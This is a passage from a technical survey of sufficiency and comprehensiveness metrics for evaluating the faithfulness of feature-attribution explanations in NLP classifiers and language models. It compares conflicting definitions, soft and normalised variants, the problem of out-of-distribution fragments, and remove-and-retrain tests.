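| Random | 0.330 / 0.058 | 0.122 / 0.034 | 0.487 / 0.081 |

On Movies, all three methods preserved the prediction far better than random scores, and the differences between them were small. On FEVER, attention only matched the random baseline for sufficiency, and the gradient did slightly worse. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, attention had clearly worse sufficiency than random scores (0.583 against 0.487), although its comprehensiveness was a little better. One possible reason is that the classifier mixes information between tokens, so the words that contributed to a high attention weight may be missing when it reads only the selected words.

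LIME did best on both measures in all three datasets. This result is less impressive because the measures favor LIME over methods that define importance differently. LIME's scores estimate how the probability changes when words are removed, and both measures are based on the same kind of change.

The scores for weak classifiers were also hard to interpret. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical trial reports, the model reached an F1 score of only 0.429, where 1 is perfect. Attention had a sufficiency of −0.023 and random scores had −0.026. Both look much better than the scores on Movies only because this model's confidence hardly depended on which words it read.

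### The same name for different numbers

Other papers use different formulas under the same names. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define sufficiency as

1 − max(0, p(c | x) − p(c | r))

They reverse the difference so that higher is better, and replace negative differences with zero to keep the score between 0 and 1. They also clip comprehensiveness at zero, but don't reverse it. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) follows the same convention for sufficiency.

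Clipping negative scores to zero discards information, since a rationale that raises the probability from 0.92 to 0.96 gets the same score as one that leaves it at 0.92. Clipping can also raise averages. If removing random words lowers the probability by 0.10 in one text and raises it by 0.10 in another, the average comprehensiveness is zero without clipping and 0.05 with it, so words with no consistent effect appear to matter.

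A third convention ignores the size of the change. In a framework first published in 2025, Sun gives a rationale a sufficiency of 1 if the classifier predicts the same class from it as from the full text, and 0 if it does not. Comprehensiveness is 1 if the prediction changes when the rationale is removed. Sun then averages over rationale lengths and texts. In the worked example, this version can't distinguish the rationale from the random words, because both leave "positive" above 0.5:

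| Version of sufficiency | Rationale | Random words | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.37 | Lower |
| Reversed and clipped (Carton and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.63 | Higher |
| Unchanged prediction (Sun) | 1 | 1 | Higher |

Averaging over many texts and lengths restores some of the lost detail, since poor rationales change the prediction more often. Counting predictions needs only the predicted label, so it works even for a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

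*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp et al.) describes sufficiency as the effect of removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing the context around it, but its formulas use the usual definitions, which are the reverse. The formulas also use the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, which reverses the sign of both scores when a two-class model is wrong. If the correct label of the example were "negative", its probability would rise from 0.08 on the full text to 0.16 on the rationale, and sufficiency would be −0.08 instead of 0.08.

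*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as ideal, and calls the difference between them the faithfulness gap. The paper describes comprehensiveness as a measure of degradation, but a low value can be good only if it measures how much of the output remains after the rationale is removed. Readers can quickly check the direction of any sufficiency score by computing it for a rationale that contains the whole text. The score will be 0 if it is a drop in probability and 1 if it is one of the reversed versions.

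### Soft sufficiency

The standard measures use a saliency map only to decide which tokens to keep. If one method scores "superb" at 0.9 and "acting" at 0.2, and another does the opposite, they get the same result as long as both words are kept and the rest of the rationale is the same. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) wanted a measure that uses the whole map. They also worried that a text with most of its words missing is unlike the classifier's training data.

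Their soft version keeps part of every token. Suppose that token *i* has an importance score *aᵢ* between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, each number in the token's embedding survives with probability *aᵢ* and otherwise becomes zero:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability aᵢ and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying numbers in matching positions. With an embedding of 100 numbers, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 of them, and one with a score of 0.2 keeps about 20. For soft comprehensiveness, each number is kept with probability 1 − *aᵢ*, so the most important tokens lose the most. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a *k*, and compares the classifier's output on the altered embeddings with its output on the full text. Zhao and Aletras make this comparison with the reversed and clipped formulas, and rescale the results by the classifier's output on an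 all-zero input.

To test whether this is an improvement, they compared explanations from five attribution methods with random ones and counted how often each measure gave the real explanation the better score. Across four datasets, soft sufficiency did so 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the standard version averaged over the five lengths. For comprehensiveness, the figures were 53% and 39%. The soft versions did better, but choosing at random would pick the real explanation half the time. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since they count as failures and clipping makes them more common. Even so, 46% is a weak result for a measure meant to identify faithful explanations, unless the attribution methods were often no better than random. On a dataset of news articles, soft sufficiency scored the real explanation better only 29% of the time, less often than the standard version.

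The soft measures also have a length problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and so tends to get better soft sufficiency whether or not its ranking is good. Huang and Chan zero whole tokens instead of individual embedding values, so the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. When Llama, a large language model, classified film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores had the better soft sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better.

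Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. With α = 2 they become 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average about 0.36. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the resulting curve. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another large language model. For soft comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat at least two of the real methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

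The standard and soft measures can also rank classifiers differently by how faithful their explanations are. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT models to detect hate speech, using human rationales to guide the models' attention, and took the attention weights as explanations. Lower sufficiency scores are better on both measures in this study. Among ten versions trained on English posts, the one with the worst standard score (0.293) had the best soft score (0.092), and the one with the best standard score (−0.033) had one of the worst soft scores (0.334).

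The effect Huang and Chan describe could explain this. All six versions that concentrated their attention on few tokens had soft scores of 0.231 or more, and all four that spread it more widely had scores of 0.197 or less. Concentrated attention leaves most tokens with scores near zero, so little of the text remains. But the Portuguese comments in the same study don't show this pattern, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

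### Applying the measures to large language models

A generative language model predicts the next token and has no classification head, so the evaluator must first choose a substitute for *p*(*c* | *x*). For a classification task, this can be the model's confidence in the words that name the label. For a longer answer, the evaluator can hold the original response fixed and use its probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens this way. It forces the model to reproduce its earlier response and multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens. A prompt token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the token to its probability without it, much like comprehensiveness for a single token.

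Huang and Chan instead compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This distance also reflects changes in the other tokens' probabilities when the probability of the original answer stays the same.

For a commercial model that returns only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* has the model write a new output from the selected sentences and uses a second model to check whether that output implies the original sentence. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method, because a large model can often produce the same statement from what it learned in training. Low comprehensiveness in this setting may therefore be due to the model's training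 as much as to a poor explanation.

*Noiser* (2025) adds soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness to get a single faithfulness score, which is convenient for comparing many methods. The sum hides conflicts between the two measures, like the one Shanklin and colleagues constructed. Adding their two scores, with sufficiency reversed, would rank words 3 and 4 above words 2 and 3, but only because the sum weights both measures equally.

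In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations change when developers remove attention layers to make a model more efficient. They used the original difference formulas on five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 200 texts from each of eight datasets. For each text, they took the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens according to LIME and a version of SHAP. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, removing one layer from Llama-3 only changed its accuracy from 0.821 to 0.820, but LIME's sufficiency score worsened from 0.127 to 0.349 and its comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, both scores were almost back to their original values. An evaluator therefore can't assume that scores measured on one version of a model hold for a slightly altered one, even when accuracy barely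 changes.

Comparing scores between different models is even riskier. On SST-2, Qwen-3 8B classified 92% of sentences correctly, and LIME had a sufficiency score of 0.367. Llama-2 classified 49% correctly, which is about chance, and LIME's score was 0.052. A lower sufficiency score is supposed to mean a better explanation, but a model that gives nearly the same answer to every text will also give it to any fragment, so a low score is easy to get. Tropeano and colleagues also note that when a model becomes less confident overall, sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both tend to shrink, because there is less probability to lose.

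## Removing words without distorting the test

An evaluator tests the rationale from the example review by running the classifier on "but acting superb". People don't write reviews like that, so the fragment is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts in the model's training data. If the probability of "positive" falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may be unreliable on broken text. The probability may also stay high even when the fragment gives no good reason for any prediction.

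### Confident predictions from meaningless fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction to demonstrate the second problem. They scored each word with gradient times input, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated both steps for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on most.

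One of their models answered questions about a passage, and they reduced only the question. They cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. As a rationale, "did" would have a sufficiency score of −0.13, better than the whole question's score of 0. On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that e-SNLI extends with rationales, they reduced the second sentence of each pair to 1.5 words on average.

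With these fragments, people's score on the questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first fell from 76% to 28%. When they had to choose between a reduced input and one shortened at random to the same length, they split almost evenly in most tasks.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident correct answers on complete inputs, and never teaches it to become unsure when an input no longer supports any answer. They therefore fine-tuned the models further, to maximise

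Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

*x* is a normal input with correct label *y*, *x̃* is a reduced input, and λ is the weight of the second term. *H* is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

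Although the fragments meant little to people, they still carried some signal for the models. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. Both models had apparently learned similar associations from the data.

### What the drop in probability depends on

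The usual objection to testing on damaged inputs comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). If a model does worse after an evaluator removes part of the input, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection that replacing words produces unfamiliar inputs needs a stronger argument. They point out that replacing the words did lower the probability given by the trained model being tested. A model familiar with such fragments might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model with different training data.

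Their own argument is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words are evidence for which class. On inputs far from the training data, the output also depends on two things that readers don't expect an explanation to reflect. One is the random seed, which sets the initial values of untrained parameters and the order of the training examples. The other is the model prior, the tendencies a model has because of its design and settings before it learns from the labelled texts.

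Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with the mask token, so every importance score is *p*(word) − *p*(mask). The mask token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, so *p*(mask) depends largely on the seed and the settings. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. If *p*(mask) is 0.5 in the first model and 0.8 in the second, the importance of "superb" is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

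Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. The argument applies to both sufficiency scores and saliency maps from LIME or occlusion, since all of them use the classifier's output on damaged text. How much it matters will vary between classifiers. The 81% agreement between Feng and colleagues' two models suggests that outputs on fragments can also reflect the data. An evaluator with enough compute could fine-tune the same model with several seeds and check whether the same rationale gets similar scores.

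### Five ways to take a word out

The formula for sufficiency doesn't specify how to remove the other words. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods:

| Method | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears, and the remaining tokens close up into a shorter text |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros |
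| Attention mask | The other tokens can't draw on it, because its attention weights are zero |
| Marginalising | A language model fills the gap with likely words several times, and the evaluator averages the classifier's predictions |

With deletion, "superb" moves from ninth place in the example review to third. With an attention mask it keeps its original position.

They fine-tuned ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI and the film-review sentences of SST-2. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because each method removed the same tokens, they attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each method makes the input.

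The mask token and the attention mask did best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.4 on SST-2; for RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.5 points on SNLI and 4.7 on SST-2. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. Hase and colleagues recommend either the mask token or the attention mask for classifiers with ordinary training.

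Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it is the only method that produces normal-looking sentences. Part of the gap probably comes from how the experiment was run. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten random selections of tokens to remove and took the majority prediction. Marginalising was too slow for this, so they used only one selection. With 80% of the tokens removed each time, the ten reduced texts together retain about 89% of the original tokens, so the other methods' predictions were based on much more of the text.

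Likely words can also change the evidence. If the language model fills the gap in "The plot is ___" with "great", that word adds support for "positive" that the review never contained. Sarpong and Commey note that realistic replacements also require the evaluator to validate the model that produces them.

Huang and Chan limit the disruption differently in large language models. In one version of their test, the model computes its attention weights on the full text and keeps them fixed when the evaluator alters the tokens. The change in output then mainly reflects the missing content rather than a new pattern of attention. However, this measures the words' contribution within the original context, not what the model would do if it received only those words.

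### Training the classifier on fragments

Hase and colleagues' main solution is to train the classifier on fragments as well as full texts. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this counterfactual training because the fragments are versions of the text that could have existed but did not.

A model trained on fragments that keep the label of their full text should learn which class the remaining words usually come from, even if some individual labels seem wrong. If "thin" is the only word left of a positive review, its training label is still "positive". But across many texts, "thin" will more often come from negative reviews, so a well-trained model should predict "negative" from it with moderate confidence. This gives the sufficiency score a clearer meaning, because the model's probability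 on the fragment estimates how strongly those words alone indicate the class.

Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of clinical trial reports. Accuracy on fragments rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

Counterfactual training changed some explanation scores substantially. Hase and colleagues used random search, which tries many random rationales of a given length and keeps the one with the best score. On SNLI, the average sufficiency of these rationales went from −1.54 percentage points with ordinary training to 15.38 with counterfactual training. With the ordinary classifiers, random search could usually find a few words that preserved all of the model's confidence, even though the shortest rationales kept only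 about two of 24 tokens. The worse score, 15.38, is more believable because two words are rarely enough to tell whether one sentence contradicts another.

On the other datasets, sufficiency changed much less, but random search's comprehensiveness always fell, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that both measures are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, because fragments that push the model's confidence close to 1 or 0 are easier to find. They warn against treating better explanation scores as a reason to choose an ordinary classifier.

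Counterfactual training produces a new classifier, so it can't repair the scores of one already in use. Its training fragments are also chosen at random, while an attribution method's are not, so the two can still differ. Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea and add a check. Language models usually learn with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while tests of explanations mask anything from 0% to 100%, and a model may lose what it learned about the mask token during fine-tuning. Madsen et al. therefore mask a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%, in half of each training batch. Before trusting a score, they compare the model's internal activations on the test fragments with those on randomly masked validation texts. If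 the difference is larger than chance would explain, the fragments are still out-of-distribution and the evaluator should not rely on the score. A smaller difference doesn't prove that the fragments are in-distribution. In experiments on 16 datasets, this training made methods that mask words, such as occlusion, consistently more faithful.

### Searching for the most sufficient words

If a good rationale is one with a low sufficiency score, an evaluator can look for it directly, without a saliency map. Checking every possible rationale is feasible only for short texts, so Hase and colleagues developed parallel local search. For a rationale of *k* tokens, it works as follows:

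1. Choose ten random sets of *k* tokens and compute the sufficiency of each.
2. In each set, swap a kept token for a removed one, and swap again if an earlier step already tried the result.
3. Move to the new set if its score is better. Otherwise stay with the old one.
4. Repeat until the ten searches have used 1,000 runs of the classifier, and return the best set.

They compared this with random search and several attribution methods, with a budget of up to 1,000 runs for each. The scores below are average sufficiency in percentage points, where lower is better:

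| Method | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, counterfactual | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 9.72 | 4.99 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | −0.24 | 0.39 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | −2.04 | −3.66 |

LIME was the best attribution method, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Random search tries many random rationales and keeps the best, without estimating which words matter. LIME uses almost its whole budget to fit a linear model of the classifier, and the words with the highest coefficients often don't form the best set, because the effect of one word can depend on the others. A short sufficient rationale may therefore exist for a text even when LIME's sufficiency score is poor.

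The result also makes a good sufficiency score weaker evidence for an attribution method. If guessing and checking can produce a very sufficient rationale, sufficiency alone can't show that the method found the words the model relied on. This is especially true for ordinary classifiers, where a search may turn up fragments like "did". If a rationale was chosen for its sufficiency, its score isn't independent evidence of its quality. Hase and colleagues recommend parallel local search only together with counterfactual training.

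LIME did better on comprehensiveness, where it beat random search on three of five datasets with ordinary classifiers and on four with counterfactually trained ones. It also has an advantage when a user wants rationales of several lengths, because one LIME map provides them all, while a search has to start again for each length.

Hase and colleagues also discuss a deeper objection to search. Suppose a model reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to get the answer "more 8s", so a search could return that one digit even if the model counted every 8 and every 1. They reply that the problem is the goal, not the search, and that anyone who wants the words the model used should define "used" and search for that. This is fair, but they are conceding that finding sufficient words is a different goal from finding the words the model used.

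### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tested image classifiers with another method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with an uninformative average colour. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the attribution method had found the important pixels, the new classifier should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed.

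Their results show how misleading a test without retraining can be. The original classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fell from 77% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. A classifier retrained on such images reached 64%. Most of the information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form. With retraining, several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random rankings.

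ROAR can underrate a method when the input is redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map might highlight only "great". When that word is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "liked", and accuracy stays high. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) solve this for text with a recursive version of ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute new saliency maps with the new classifier, mask the next 10%, and so on. If the new classifier relies on "liked", a faithful map will highlight it, and the next step removes it.

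Madsen and colleagues score each attribution method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, divided by the largest area possible, which a method would reach if accuracy fell to its lowest level immediately. For RoBERTa on IMDb film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 35% and the plain gradient 25%. On a synthetic question-answering task, the plain gradient scored 34% and Integrated Gradients −28%, which is worse than random masking. No method was best in every case, so they advise measuring faithfulness again for each model and task.

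Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each. Recursive ROAR retrains the model for every 10% of tokens removed and recomputes saliency maps for the whole dataset each time, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP. Retraining also evaluates an attribution method for a type of model, not for the one classifier whose highlights a user wants to check. Both versions of ROAR remove the highlighted words, so they test comprehensiveness more than sufficiency.

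Removing words can also reveal the label. If the map for each negative review highlights "bad", masking removes the word from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones such as "not bad". The new classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

Other flaws in the test can make a saliency map look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps for images before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because pixels chosen from a blurred map form connected patches, and removing patches destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing half of the pixels at random, but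 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same size. Song and colleagues tested only images, but a method that highlights whole phrases might gain a similar advantage on text.

### Correcting the classifier's output

A less demanding remedy leaves the classifier unchanged. When an evaluator removes parts of the input, a model's predictions often shift towards one class, an effect known as missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show this effect in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* with a brain-scan classifier that drifts towards "healthy" as they black out parts of the image, even when the tumour stays visible. Similarly, a review classifier that leans towards "negative" on fragments would make every rationale for "positive" look worse than it should.

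They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on damaged inputs. To correct it, they pass the logits *z* through a linear function:

z′ = Wz + b

They choose the matrix *W* and the vector *b* so that the corrected predictions on damaged inputs match the original predictions on complete ones as closely as possible. For two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. Because the bias grows with the amount removed, they recommend a separate correction for each removal rate. On medical images, text and tables, these separate corrections often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning the model on damaged inputs. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than fine-tuning.

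The evidence for sufficiency is more limited. Sridhar and colleagues report better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP after the correction, but only on brain scans. Some improvement is also likely regardless of the quality of the highlights, because the correction is trained to restore the original prediction, and sufficiency measures how well that prediction is preserved. A fair test would apply the same correction to random rationales and check whether the gap between them and the real ones widens. The correction also uses only the logits, so it can remove an average lean towards one class but can't distinguish a meaningful fragment from a meaningless one with the same logits.

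Evaluators who can neither retrain nor correct the classifier must still choose a replacement method, but the choice may matter less than Hase and colleagues' accuracy gaps suggest. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed the sufficiency of human rationales on 14 versions of six classification tasks, once by deleting the other words and once by masking them. The two methods' average scores correlated at 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia, a small generative model. The scores had the same sign in 13 of the 14 versions for BERT and in 12 for Pythia, even though Pythia was pretrained without a mask token and a random embedding was used instead.

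These are averages over whole datasets, so the two methods could still disagree on a single review. The agreement also doesn't show that either score is undistorted, because both methods give the classifier a text with most of its words missing, which may distort both scores in the same way.

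## Interpreting a sufficiency score

No fixed threshold separates good sufficiency scores from bad ones. The 0.08 in the example means that the classifier gives "positive" almost the same probability when given only "but acting superb" as when given the full review. Whether 0.08 is a good score depends on what the classifier predicts when given no words and on how low the score could go for this classifier. Even an excellent score supports only the claim that these words alone are enough for this classifier to make this prediction.

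### What the classifier predicts from nothing

WikiAttack is a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, with human rationales that mark the attacking words. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which annotators had nothing to mark. The empty rationale still gets a sufficiency of 0.971 on their reversed scale, where 1 is perfect, because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default and so makes the same prediction for an empty input as for the full comment.

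To correct for such defaults, they compute the null difference, which is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the classifier receives an empty input:

null difference = max(0, p(c | x) − p(c | ∅))

Here ∅ is the empty input. The harmless comment has a null difference of 1 − 0.971 = 0.029, so its words hardly affected the prediction. The null difference depends on how common each class is in the training data, on constants the model adds regardless of the text, and on how well calibrated the model's probabilities are, meaning how closely they match the share of predictions that are right.

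The normalised scores express sufficiency and comprehensiveness relative to the null difference. If *S* is the reversed sufficiency, 1 minus the drop in probability, then

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(c | x) − p(c | x∖r)) / null difference

Suppose the classifier in the running example gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 for an empty input. The null difference is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. The rationale has *S*(*r*) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the empty input has *S*(∅) = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so normalised sufficiency is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. Substituting the definition of *S* gives a form that is easier to read:

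normalised sufficiency = (p(c | r) − p(c | ∅)) / (p(c | x) − p(c | ∅))

The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 with no words and 0.92 with the full review. The three highlighted words alone account for three quarters of that increase. The three random words from the earlier example gave 0.55, which is below 0.60, so their normalised sufficiency is negative, and Carton and colleagues clip it to 0.

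Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.62 / 0.32, or about 1.94, which is clipped to 1. The unclipped score exceeds 1 because the remaining words, "The plot is thin the is", give "positive" a probability of only 0.30, half of what the empty input gives. These words are evidence for "negative", but the clipped score doesn't show this.

In Carton and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa, the rationales for "no attack" looked barely more informative than an empty input after normalisation. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for "refutes" predictions than for "supports" predictions, apparently because the model leaned towards "supports" by default. Normalisation removed this difference. A similar difference on film reviews remained after normalisation, so a default towards one class can't explain it.

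Normalised scores are unreliable when the null difference is small. For the harmless comment, a change of 0.01 in the probability from a rationale would move its normalised sufficiency by about a third of the scale. If the null difference is zero, the formula divides by zero. The empty input is also very unlike the training data, so its probability may depend on the random seed. To construct this input, Carton and colleagues delete all the words, while *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of court cases, masks all the text. A classifier may well respond differently to no tokens than to 500 mask tokens.

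Another option is to give no explanation for a default prediction. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for small sets of words that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold. If the output for an uninformative input already exceeds the threshold, their method returns nothing. They reason that the model would reach the same decision for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say which part of this text was responsible. With a threshold of 0.5, the example review would get no rationale, because the model already gives "positive" 0.60 on the empty input. With a threshold of 0.8, "but acting superb" would qualify as a rationale.

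### Why raw scores can't be compared across models

The null difference is only one way a model affects its scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) uses toy models to show that correct saliency maps can get different sufficiency scores. Each model has four features and outputs 1 when all are present. In model A, the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and in model B they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each model adds up these contributions, so its correct saliency map is the list of contributions.

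One version of sufficiency removes the features one at a time, starting with the least important, and averages the drop in output over all steps. For model A, the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. For model B, they are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.35. Model B gets the better, lower score only because it relies on fewer features. Carton and colleagues' normalisation can't correct for this, because both models have a null difference of 1.

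Interactions between features have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal for two more models, each of which has two pairs of features, worth 0.7 and 0.3:

| Model | Best possible sufficiency | Worst possible sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A: contributions spread over four features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B: contributions concentrated on one feature | 0.35 | 0.90 |
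| C: either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| D: both features of a pair are required | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Lower is better, so the worst possible map for model C scores better than the best possible map for model D.

Normalized AOPC rescales each score to the range that is possible for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

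The correct maps for models A and B now both get 0, the best value for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the best value is 1.

The limits are hard to find. A text of *N* tokens has *N*! possible orders, so trying them all is practical only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps the *B* most promising at each step. This takes about *B* × *N*² runs of the model. With *B* = 5, BERT took about a minute for a 100-token text on a powerful graphics processor and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. Classifiers for AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed *B* = 1,000 before the limits stopped changing, even though the articles were fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models respond to combinations of words, which a search with a small *B* misses.

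One study tested twelve fine-tuned language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On longer Yelp reviews, Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised sufficiency rankings was only 0.47 for models, but 0.97 for attribution methods within the same model. The researchers therefore consider normalisation unnecessary for choosing the best attribution method for one classifier, but essential for comparing classifiers, even copies of the same model trained with different seeds. They found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models.

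The beam search used to set the lower limit looks for the fragments that best preserve the prediction. Hase and colleagues found that such searches can succeed by exploiting a classifier's odd behaviour on broken text. If a meaningless fragment sets the lower limit, a sensible saliency map will look worse than it should.

Raw scores can also shift while a single model trains. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, while the sufficiency of the same human rationales kept fluctuating. Most of the changes were small, but they could alter the result of a close comparison.

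### Sufficiency as contextual impact

If a low sufficiency score means that a rationale is informative, then rationales with low scores should be useful for training. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp and colleagues tested this with human rationales from six datasets:

- AURC-8: does a sentence contain an argument? One version tests on the topics used in training, and another on new topics.
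- SST: is a film-review snippet positive or negative?
- HateXplain: is a post hateful, offensive or normal? One version counts every word that any annotator marked, and another only the words that all of them marked.
- e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
- CoNLL-chunk: does a sentence contain a certain type of phrase? There are four versions, one per type.
- CoNLL-NER: does a sentence mention a person, an organisation, a place or another kind of name? There are again four versions.

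They fine-tuned four models of similar size on all 14 versions, three times each. BERT and ModernBERT read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo are generative models that read from left to right.

Kamp and colleagues prefer to call the sufficiency score "contextual impact" because it measures what the words outside the rationale add. A positive score means the context raises the probability of the correct label, and a negative score means the context lowers it. In one review, the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" alone produced a higher probability for "positive" than the full text did. Average scores were mostly positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, even though both models received the same rationales.

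They measured the usefulness of rationales in two ways. In the first, they trained a model to recognise which tokens belong to the rationale, and divided its F1 score by that of a baseline that gives every token the more common label. In the second, called attention regularisation, they trained the classifier to direct its attention to the rationale by minimising

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

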